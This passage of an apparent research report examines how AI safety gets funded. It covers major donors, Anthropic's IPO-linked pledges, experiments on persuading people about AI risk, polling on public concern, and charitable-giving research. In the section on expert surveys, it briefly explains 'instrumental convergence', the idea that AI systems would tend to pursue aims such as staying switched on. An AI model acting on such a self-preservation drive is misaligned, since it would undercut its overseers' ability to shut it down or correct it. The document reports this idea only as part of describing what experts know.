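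Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient, gave a similar account of its motives in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said the group took up AI safety about ten years earlier, when it seemed much stranger, because a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention. He also thinks philanthropy is most useful for causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them, a view that leads a funder to look for causes the public has missed.

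### Buterin's windfall

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made what may be the largest single gift in the field's history, and its size was an accident. The makers of a joke currency called Shiba Inu had sent him an enormous number of their coins as a publicity stunt, without his asking. In May 2021, when the price was near its peak, he destroyed most of them and gave much of the rest to charity. The Future of Life Institute's share came to about $665 million, more than all the funders in Manifund's bulletin combined gave to AI safety in 2025.

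Buterin had already given MIRI about $764,000 worth of ether during its fundraiser at the end of 2017. It is harder to establish what first interested him in the cause, but it happened years before the windfall, when he had far less to give, and no campaign in 2021 produced the gift. This makes it difficult to measure the results of outreach year by year. A fundraiser who looked in 2018 would have credited the outreach that convinced him with less than a million dollars.

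### The sceptic on the phone

Dario Amodei, who was also on the May 2011 call, didn't accept Tallinn's case. Tallinn had compared AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, that it could look quite different from what the Institute imagined, and that trying to defuse it might set it off. He found the idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that it probably wouldn't apply to the machines people ended up building.

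By 2015 Amodei was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI lab of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, and was advising Open Philanthropy. He was already seriously worried about AI, partly for reasons of his own. He suggested to Open Philanthropy's staff that the use of advanced AI in weapons and great-power rivalry might be one of the most serious and least studied dangers. In 2021 he and six others founded Anthropic, an AI company whose shares may soon fund a great deal of philanthropy.

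He came to the subject through work in AI and arguments with people he knew. He heard the Singularity Institute's ideas through Karnofsky and Tallinn, but rejected them in the form he first encountered. His interest in giving money away is older. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) retells a story from Jared Kaplan, another of the founders. When the two were doctoral students with little money, they shared a car to an event and spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

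Much less is known about Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Some of them surely first read about AI risk on a blog or in a book and chose their careers accordingly. Outreach created donors in these cases by leading people to jobs in AI, but nobody has counted them. Their giving does show that people who know a lot about AI risk may prefer another cause. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes how a popular technology podcast set off a wave of gifts from AI workers in the summer of 2026. Mass media clearly moved large sums in this case, but the money went to help chickens, pigs and other farm animals rather than to AI safety.

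### Rich people who heard and did not give

Everyone described so far gave money, which is why anyone has asked how they heard of AI risk. A billionaire who read *Superintelligence*, found it alarming and kept funding hospitals instead would not appear in these histories. The histories can therefore show that a way of hearing about AI risk sometimes leads to a donation, but not how often.

Nobody can tell from the donors alone how often each route works or which is the better investment. Suppose that 500 very rich people read the book and two of them became donors, while ten had a long private conversation with a researcher and two of those became donors. The histories would include two donors from each route, even though the conversation worked fifty times as often. The book might still be the better investment, because reaching one more reader costs almost nothing.

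We know of two people who might have given but didn't, because Yudkowsky named them in advance. In 1996 he wished that Bill Gates could be struck by a vision of the Singularity, and in 2000 he imagined Marc Andreessen giving ten million dollars. Both men eventually heard the argument. Gates said in 2015 that he agreed with Musk about the danger and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. But he has spent his fortune mainly on health and poverty, has not become a significant funder of AI safety, and is not among the funders in the bulletin. Andreessen published an essay in 2023 that dismissed the idea of AI killing everyone. Two cases are very few, but they are a fairer sample than the donors because Yudkowsky picked them before anyone knew whether they would give.

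The donors' own accounts also call for some caution. Donors are often asked why they gave years afterwards, and a single book or conversation makes a better answer than a slow accumulation of hints. Tallinn's 2011 account is unusually good evidence because he gave it early, to a sceptic who was pressing him. A proper study would start with a list compiled for another purpose, such as the billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge (a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth) by the end of 2012. Researchers would ask each person when they first heard of AI risk, from whom, and what they did about it. The list would include Musk, Gates, Moskovitz and Tuna, along with many people who never gave money to the field.

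### The money from the AI companies

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, in an offering that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Some of that value is due to go to charity by three routes, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out in detail:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
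- Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, and the company matches these pledges, three for one in the case of longer-serving staff. The matching shares add some $53 billion. Both estimates assume a price of $95 a share.
- The seven founders have said that they will give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

At $83 a share, the three together would be worth nearly $250 billion. That is over a hundred times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, but the comparison is misleading. The founders' pledge is the least certain part. The company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled amounts, dates or recipients. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The Public Benefit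 Fund has no timetable for payouts. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

The money is also not set aside for AI safety. Anthropic's early commitments include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs, and $150 million for a program that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which counts as political spending, not charity. Charities for the global poor and for animals are preparing for donations from the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to grow quickly if the money comes.

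Berger's figure is the one quoted most often, and it also covers every cause. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Her model assumed that the new donors would spend 10% of this a year, which Berger told Smith would be "in the ballpark of $40-ish billion". That annual sum would be less than a tenth of all American giving. Berger said he had basically no idea how much of it would pass through Coefficient.

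If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the bulletin together expect to give in 2026. Coefficient says it is spending faster partly to build up organisations now, so that they can make good use of new money when it arrives.

### How much of it comes from public awareness?

Very little of the recent growth in funding seems to come from public alarm. The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking attributed the increase to faster progress in AI, AI companies' revenues, his own daily use of the technology, and the expected wave of donations. He didn't mention public opinion. The timing also supports his explanation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in early September, when millions of people learned that AI researchers see a serious chance of human extinction. Coefficient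 had committed its $352 million the month before, and the bulletin already projected a billion dollars for the year.

The public helped create the new fortunes by buying AI products and shares in AI companies. People bought them because the technology was useful, and most would have done so even if they had never heard of existential risk. Whether the resulting money goes to AI safety depends on what the founders and employees of a few companies believe.

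The stronger argument that awareness brings funding comes from the early years. Without the Singularity Institute's essays, Tallinn might not have become a donor or helped to found the organisation that held the Puerto Rico conference. Karnofsky would also have had fewer people asking him about AI without LessWrong. If 1% of Coefficient's AI grants in 2026 can be credited to this early outreach, that is about $10 million, nearly twice the Institute's total income from 2010 to 2013.

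One per cent is only an illustration, and the true share could be much higher or close to zero. AI has improved so fast that rich people in Silicon Valley would eventually have started worrying without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and Russell and other scientists would have been there to advise them. The early outreach most likely brought serious funding several years sooner, which could be worth a great deal because it gave the field time to train researchers. That outreach was through essays, a difficult book and an invitation-only conference, and it reached a few thousand readers and a few dozen important people. Campos and Schiff describe the field as a project led by an elite, unlike the mass movements for the climate or for animals, and the histories of its donors support this description.

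Almost everyone who is about to have Anthropic money already knows about AI risk, so telling them again will not raise much. The field will also get less from them because they have other causes to choose from, and because Coefficient, the obvious place to send money for AI safety, reports that its main constraint is a lack of staff. The money also depends on the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If a disaster made the public much more frightened of AI and the shares collapsed as a result, there could be less money for safety despite the greater awareness.

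## Does outreach change what people believe about AI risk?

The histories of the large donors leave out everyone who heard about AI risk and didn't care. Experiments can count those people. Researchers can survey the same audience before and after it hears the argument, or show the argument to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the rest. Only a handful of researchers have done this for AI risk, mostly with small samples, and they usually took their last measurement within minutes of presenting the argument.

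### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what an audience believed at the start and end of an event at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The last 13 minutes went to the audience.

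Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The size of this rise is partly a result of the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, which were 20 points wide around the middle, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median couldn't rise from 50% by less than 20 points. The mean, which is less sensitive to this, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and 54 (61%) stayed in the same range.

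Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People at every level of familiarity started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger rise. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the argument new and alarming might conclude afterward that they had known very little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

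The study had no control group. People who see the same question again after an hour-long talk may guess what answer the speaker hopes for. The survey was anonymous, which gave them less reason to please him, but he was one of the two researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. If all 40 kept their original estimates, the share who raised theirs falls from 33% to 22%. Kestin and Soares did not contact anyone again, so nobody knows how many of the 29 still held their new estimate a week later.

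The audience was also far from typical and probably included few sceptics. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The Harvard audience put the danger at about 50%, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

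The event drew people who were curious or already sympathetic, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if Soares spoke to a random sample of Americans. It is a better guide to what a charity can expect from its own events, which draw similar people. Even in this audience, the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. A fundraiser might care more about that change than about the estimates, since people who strongly agree seem more likely to act, although nobody asked this audience for money.

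### Experts were harder to move

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested written arguments on people who work with AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Of the 111 people in the sample, two thirds were academics and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

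The survey software gave each participant one of four texts at random:

- An excerpt by Stuart Russell, the textbook author whom Open Philanthropy had consulted in 2014, summarising why AI might not do what people want.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies.
- Part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which sets out a vivid and emotional scenario for the near future.
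- A WIRED article about blocking the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither extinction nor AI that matches human abilities.

The WIRED article was the comparison. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small for Field to rule out chance. People who had read a frightening scenario responded much like those who had read the WIRED article. Some participants resented the attempt to persuade them, and one complained about the assigned text, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, although it didn't clearly change their views either.

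The survey was too small to show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Field would probably have noticed if half of Russell's readers had changed their minds, but could easily have missed a modest effect. A text that persuades one expert in ten could still be well worth sending out, and a survey of this size couldn't distinguish it from one that persuades nobody.

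Field is more hopeful about outreach than these results suggest, because many of the experts surveyed did not know basic ideas from AI safety, and those who knew the least were also the least worried. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from never having heard the arguments, in which case explaining them should help.

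The pattern is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and some of them become safety researchers. People also don't generally become more worried as they learn more about AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 scenarios, and the experts saw less risk and more benefit. A professor can know a great deal about how AI works without having studied the case for existential risk.

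In both the Harvard audience and Field's sample, people who already knew the subject well changed their views little. This matters for fundraising because most employees of AI companies also know the subject well. An outreach group can expect to change more minds per hour among people who have never thought about AI risk, but few of them have Anthropic shares to donate.

### Three minutes of reading

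Noah Wilson, an advocate of building a mass movement for AI safety, reported much larger effects on the public. Wilson's pilot study had 100 participants in the United States, of whom 20 were friends and family. The other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, at a total cost of $125.71. Each person read one of four short texts: a list of experts' worries, an explanation of how a machine might take its instructions too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Participants took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

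The difference between 79% here and 33% at Harvard is probably due largely to how the questions were asked. Kestin and Soares asked participants for an estimate twice and calculated the change. Wilson asked people once, after they had read a text about the dangers of AI, how it had affected their concern. Polite or hurried participants tend to say that a text had some effect, and friends of the researcher are even more likely to say so. People are also bad at remembering what they thought before. Every participant read something alarming, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have said "more concerned" after reading an unrelated article.

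Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228, which measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect on concern. Wilson treats it as confirmation that the reading had a moderate impact, but it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same amount, however large, or had no effect. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average score for increased concern, at 1.88, compared with 1.24 for the text on literal-minded machines. It would be reasonable to test these two again with a few hundred readers each.

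### Extinction and everyday harms

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, showed members of the public news items and videos about AI risk, and asked them before and after to list the most likely causes of human extinction. More people listed AI afterwards. An advantage of this method is that the first question doesn't mention AI, so people who name it must have thought of it themselves. But by the second time they had just seen news or videos about AI, so they could list it simply because they remembered it, even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

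The strongest evidence that a message can change public opinion about AI risk comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. They wanted to test a long-standing complaint from researchers who study present harms, such as biased software and misinformation, that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. They registered their analysis plans in advance.

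Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which generally still worried them more. Because people were randomly assigned the headlines they saw, and the sample was a hundred times the size of Wilson's, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the result shows only how headlines affected answers given soon afterwards.

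The finding that one worry doesn't push out another is not very surprising, because a person can tick "very concerned" for extinction, bias and job losses alike. But journalists have limited space and donors have limited money, so extinction could still crowd out other harms in the news or in charity budgets.

None of these studies measured donations. An experimenter could do so cheaply, for instance by giving each participant a $5 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to an AI safety charity.

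### Most people think AI is moving too fast

Outside the laboratory, most Americans already think AI is advancing too quickly, as outreach groups would like them to. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February, while only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In a YouGov (2026) poll that finished on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a share of 64% in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

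The September poll is a rough test of mass publicity, because it came three weeks after the online panic of early September. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same as in Pew's February poll. Pew had offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Among those with a view, three quarters said AI was moving too quickly, a larger share than in September. The pollsters and wordings differ, so this isn't evidence of a fall. But if the panic had persuaded a large part of the country that AI was moving too fast, the September poll should have shown it. The panic may still have made people who already held that view much more worried.

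Other questions draw even larger majorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Few people seem likely to say that human control is unimportant. A Quinnipiac University poll from the same week asked a tougher question that mentioned a drawback. In that poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

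People who worry about AI may not be worried about anything that AI safety groups work on. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% of voters named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts, and 21% named job losses. That leaves about a quarter for everything else, including extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. When the polling company Verasight offered a list of seven AI policies in July, the most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026).

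These people have reason to want something done about AI, but no particular reason to pay for research on controlling superhuman machines. A charity that counts the 64% as potential supporters will greatly overestimate how many it has.

### Few people put AI near the top

Polls can also measure belief and concern separately. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried about AI little or not at all. At least 39% must therefore have accepted an idea that the Singularity Institute spent years trying to get across, without worrying much about AI.

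In a poll of voters by The Argument, an American online magazine, 25% thought AI could lead to human extinction but did not rank AI as an important issue. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

Estimates of how many people consider AI a top issue vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask in different ways. AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to name the five most important problems for the government to work on in the coming year, without giving them a list. *What the public really thinks about AI* reports that 3% of them mentioned anything to do with technology, AI or social media, and that 7% of voters in a Navigator survey put AI among their top five issues. In October 2026, AP-NORC asked which issues were among the most important to people's vote in the midterm elections, and 35% included AI.

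| What people had to do | Share who chose AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Name five problems for the government, with no list | 3% (with technology and social media) | *What the public really thinks about AI* |
| Give their top five issues | 7% | *What the public really thinks about AI* |
| Give their top two issues | 6% | The Argument |
| Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |

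Much of the difference between the 3% in December and the 35% in October comes from the questions, so the two figures don't show that concern grew more than tenfold in a year. In October people could choose as many issues as they liked, and 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Counting only these four and AI, the average person chose more than three. People who must name a problem unprompted, or who can choose only two, have to leave most issues out.

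The stricter questions seem more useful for predicting donations, because most people give to only a few causes. A cause that ranks fifteenth on someone's list of worries may get nothing, even if the worry is sincere.

Election-day polling let voters name only one issue as the most important facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining 30% or so were divided among all other issues, including AI, health care, immigration and the war.

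AI does seem to be becoming more important to the public, even if the polls exaggerate how fast. Gizmodo reported on a survey in which AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had risen more in importance over the past year than any other, overtaking guns, abortion and climate change.

Climate change suggests that convincing people of a risk may not make it a priority for them. Climate campaigners have had decades, large budgets and the support of most scientists. According to BusinessGreen's *It's the saliency, stupid*, clear majorities want more action on the climate, but only 1% of voters call it their top issue. AI safety campaigners could likewise persuade most of the public and still find that few voters consider AI risk their top issue.

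Some advocates of outreach already think the main problem is that people don't give AI risk enough priority. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that "it isn't yet extremely important to them". Wiblin, who works at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, asks readers to talk to friends, post on social media and contact their representatives. He wants public pressure on governments, which needs far more people to care than fundraising does, since one very worried billionaire can fund a research institute.

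### Campaigns, products and power bills

Americans have become more negative about AI. In March 2026, 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Outreach groups were active during those months, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out then, but AI companies were even more active. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the same poll, reports that people were using AI more even as their views of it worsened, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs.

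The Harvard results allow a rough estimate of how much outreach it would take to produce such a change on its own. The United States has about 270 million adults, so 11 points is roughly 30 million people. If one listener in three changed their mind, as at Harvard, campaigners would have had to reach 90 million adults with something as persuasive as an hour with Soares, and the effect would have had to last until the poll. This estimate is crude, because expecting harm in daily life differs from expecting extinction, and people who are convinced go on to convince others. Still, it seems unlikely that any safety group came close to outreach on that scale.

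The worries about AI that people name most often are about jobs and data centers, and AI safety groups have done little to spread them. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Job fears have grown without much need for campaigns because people can see for themselves what a chatbot does with the kind of work they are paid for. Data centers are even more visible, and 72% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed building one in their own community.

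Incidents probably affect the salience of AI risk more than belief in it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, feared that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public. Wiblin also expects future incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern. He attributes part of the shift so far to people speaking up, and says each person who voices a worry makes it easier for the next to do so. That is plausible, because people judge what is reasonable to believe by listening to those they trust. But he has no measurements of this effect, and he was trying to get his readers to speak up.

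The effects of a campaign can't always be separated from those of an event. As Ortutay and Sanders note, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown. Reporters cover such statements as news, without any outreach group paying for it. Yet some of those leaders first learned about AI risk through the small circle around the Singularity Institute. If a 2008 essay alarmed someone who now runs a laboratory and whose warnings reach tens of millions of people, the essay deserves part of the credit for those people's concern. Earlier outreach also affects how people interpret incidents. When an AI system does something its makers didn't intend, a reader who knows the argument about loss of control may see a warning sign where another reader sees a software bug.

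## Do people who become worried give money?

People who start to worry about AI can respond in several ways, most of which cost less than donating. No published experiment seems to have persuaded people of the danger and then let them donate to a charity that works only on AI. In the closest experiments, people could donate to a fund for existential risks in general. Most of the other evidence comes from research on ordinary charities and from causes that became famous before AI did.

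Even a small share of Americans' charitable giving would add a lot to AI safety funding. According to Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of 4,890 American adults in the summer of 2024, 54% had given to charity in the past year. Individual Americans gave $374 billion in 2023. If 0.1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $374 million a year, about two thirds of what its main funders gave in 2025.

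### What makes people give

Most people who give do so because somebody asked them. A 2011 review of more than 500 studies of giving, by René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking, cites surveys in the United States and the Netherlands in which about 85% of gifts followed a request. Charities tend to ask people they expect to give, which inflates the figure, but experiments also suggest that asking increases giving. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman stationed Salvation Army bell-ringers outside a supermarket and found that far more shoppers gave if the ringer said "please give" than if the ringer only rang, though many others used another door to avoid the ringer. A frightening article about AI that doesn't ask for money probably misses most of the gifts it could have brought in.

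People also give more when they know that others have. Jen Shang and Rachel Croson had an American public radio station tell some callers, before they pledged, that another member had given $300. Those callers gave about $13 more on average than callers who heard nothing about other donors, and they were more likely to give again the next year.

The evidence that donors respond to a single, identifiable victim is weaker than its fame suggests. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. But in 2023 another team reported that the girl's story made no difference when they repeated the study with about 1,000 people and hypothetical money.

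Donors also want their gift to achieve something. Nautilus' *This Philosophical Argument Convinced People to Give More to Charity* describes a contest to find an argument that would persuade people to donate a surprise bonus. The philosopher Peter Singer and a co-author won with an argument about preventable blindness in poor countries, where it is easy to see what the money buys. Rethink Priorities asked some people how important ten causes were, and asked others whether they supported donations to them. The two sets of answers mostly agreed, but nuclear weapons scored much lower on donations than on importance. Rethink Priorities suggests this is because people see little chance of a donation doing any good.

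### Why AI risk is a hard cause to raise money for

Human extinction has no victims yet, so a charity trying to prevent it can't introduce donors to anyone their gifts have saved. Few people know anyone who gives to AI safety. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and only 1 or 2% of American adults have even a rough idea of what it is.

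Self-interest also gives people little reason to donate. If research prevents a catastrophe, people who gave nothing survive along with the donors, and no single $50 donation noticeably changes the odds. Someone who cares about others has more reason to give, but still has to judge which research will help, which is hard even for professionals. In 2012, Karnofsky took the danger seriously and still thought that giving the Singularity Institute money might do harm. The largest funders may also discourage small donors, since someone who learns that one couple pays for more than half of the field could reasonably wonder what another $50 would add.

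Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured how much uncertainty and distance in time put people off helping future people, in six studies with 5,095 participants. In the first, participants chose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, with a probability from 0 to 100%. A 10% chance of saving ten people saves one life on average, so someone who requires a 75% chance values future lives much less than present ones. Participants demanded a higher probability the further in the future the ten people lived. Direct questions gave similar results. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports that in two samples 47 to 61% of people preferred to put the present generation first, while 18 to 34% preferred to treat future people as equals.

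Distance in time may be less of an obstacle for AI than these results imply. The choices were hypothetical, and even the nearest future beneficiaries lived a century away, whereas many people who work on AI safety expect the danger within years or decades. A donor who believes them needs to care only about people alive today. Uncertainty about whether a donation will help is harder to overcome, because nobody can say how much a research grant lowers the chance of extinction. Doubt about success made Law and colleagues' participants less willing to help present people as well as future ones.

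*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that engaging the public directly on existential risk may not be a viable strategy, and recommends more concrete messages. Such messages might well suit a campaign for regulation that covers several dangers at once. They work less well for a charity that wants to study how to control superhuman machines, because people who give money to stop job losses or fraud will expect the charity to work on those problems.

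### Experiments with real donations

*Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) came closest to testing donations to AI safety. The study used arguments for longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. In one experiment with 969 Americans, some watched the first ten minutes of a lecture by the philosopher William MacAskill, some read four pages of his book and wrote about them, and the rest filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $10 to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI safety and other existential risks.

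Both the lecture and the book extract raised donations by about a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a random person from the lecture group would give more than a random person from the questionnaire group roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the lecture had no effect. Only one participant would actually receive the $10, so promising all of it to charity cost each person only about a cent on average. People in the lecture and book groups, like the Harvard audience, could also guess what answer was hoped for, while those who filled in the questionnaire could not.

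In the next experiment, which had a better comparison, 844 people watched either MacAskill's lecture or an Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject. They could then earn between 10 and 30 cents a page for the same fund by doing a dull task, picking out numbers with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Agreement with longtermism averaged 71 out of 100 after MacAskill's lecture and 66 after the other one, but both groups took on about 3.4 of the 15 pages on offer. Because the researchers changed both the task and the comparison, it isn't clear which change made the earlier effect disappear.

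People who agreed more strongly with longtermism did take on more pages, and Syropoulos and colleagues infer that the lecture increased effort indirectly, by strengthening that belief. That inference is weak, because generous people may be more willing both to agree with a kind-sounding philosophy and to do a boring task for charity. In the donation experiment, agreement with longtermism explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts. The book extract in that experiment raised donations without clearly changing beliefs, so people can apparently give more without being more convinced. In separate work, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) increased gifts to an environmental charity by making people feel more responsible for future generations, rather than by telling them about a danger.

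Climate researchers have run much larger tests. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best message strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3%, but none got people to do more of a laborious task that paid for tree planting, and several got them to do less.

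*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and found some that raised real donations. The most effective described the country's natural monuments as sacred and asked people to write about whether they should stay pure. It raised the average gift by 7% of the maximum possible gift, again about a fifth of a standard deviation. The message was more a political and moral appeal than a lesson about the climate, and it seems to have worked by connecting the cause to values people already had. An AI safety charity could try the same approach, but it would first have to find a value that people already hold and that connects to AI safety.

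Among the people in this study who saw no message, 73% committed to moving their money out of banks that finance fossil fuels and 65% to attending climate marches, but only 22% reported signing up for a newsletter. About half gave away some of the money the researchers had offered them, though people give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings. Goldwert and colleagues wrote to the study's participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether any of the effects had lasted.

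### Climate change: wide concern, 2% of giving

Most people want more action on climate change, but efforts to cut emissions received only about 2.1% of the world's philanthropic giving in 2024, or between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). That was the first year the share passed 2%.

Climate change receives a small share of giving for a cause that so many people consider important. In Rethink Priorities' survey, Democrats rated its importance at 8.7 out of 10 on average and Republicans at 5.8, while respondents as a whole rated cancer research at about 9. That share is still large compared with that of AI safety, which received less than a tenth of one per cent of world giving in 2025. If people worried about AI eventually gave the field the same share that climate change receives, it would be more than twenty times as large as it was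 that year.

However, the growth of climate giving does not follow public concern very closely. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts the total from foundations at $6 billion in 2024, up 30% from 2023 and more than double the 2020 figure. The number of worried people can't have doubled over the same period in countries where most people were already worried. A few donors' decisions to give very large sums are a likelier explanation. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged $10 billion in 2020. Public concern may have influenced him and other rich donors, but it had been high for years before they acted.

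Climate change is an imperfect guide to AI because people worried about the climate can spend money on the problem without donating. They can buy a heat pump or an electric car, and investors can profit from wind farms. The world invested $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, more than a hundred times what philanthropists gave to climate causes. Someone who fears losing control of AI has nothing comparable to buy, so more of that concern could lead to donations. Americans' views of AI risk also differ much less by party than their views of climate change, which gives a charity more potential donors.

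### Nuclear weapons: one foundation leaves

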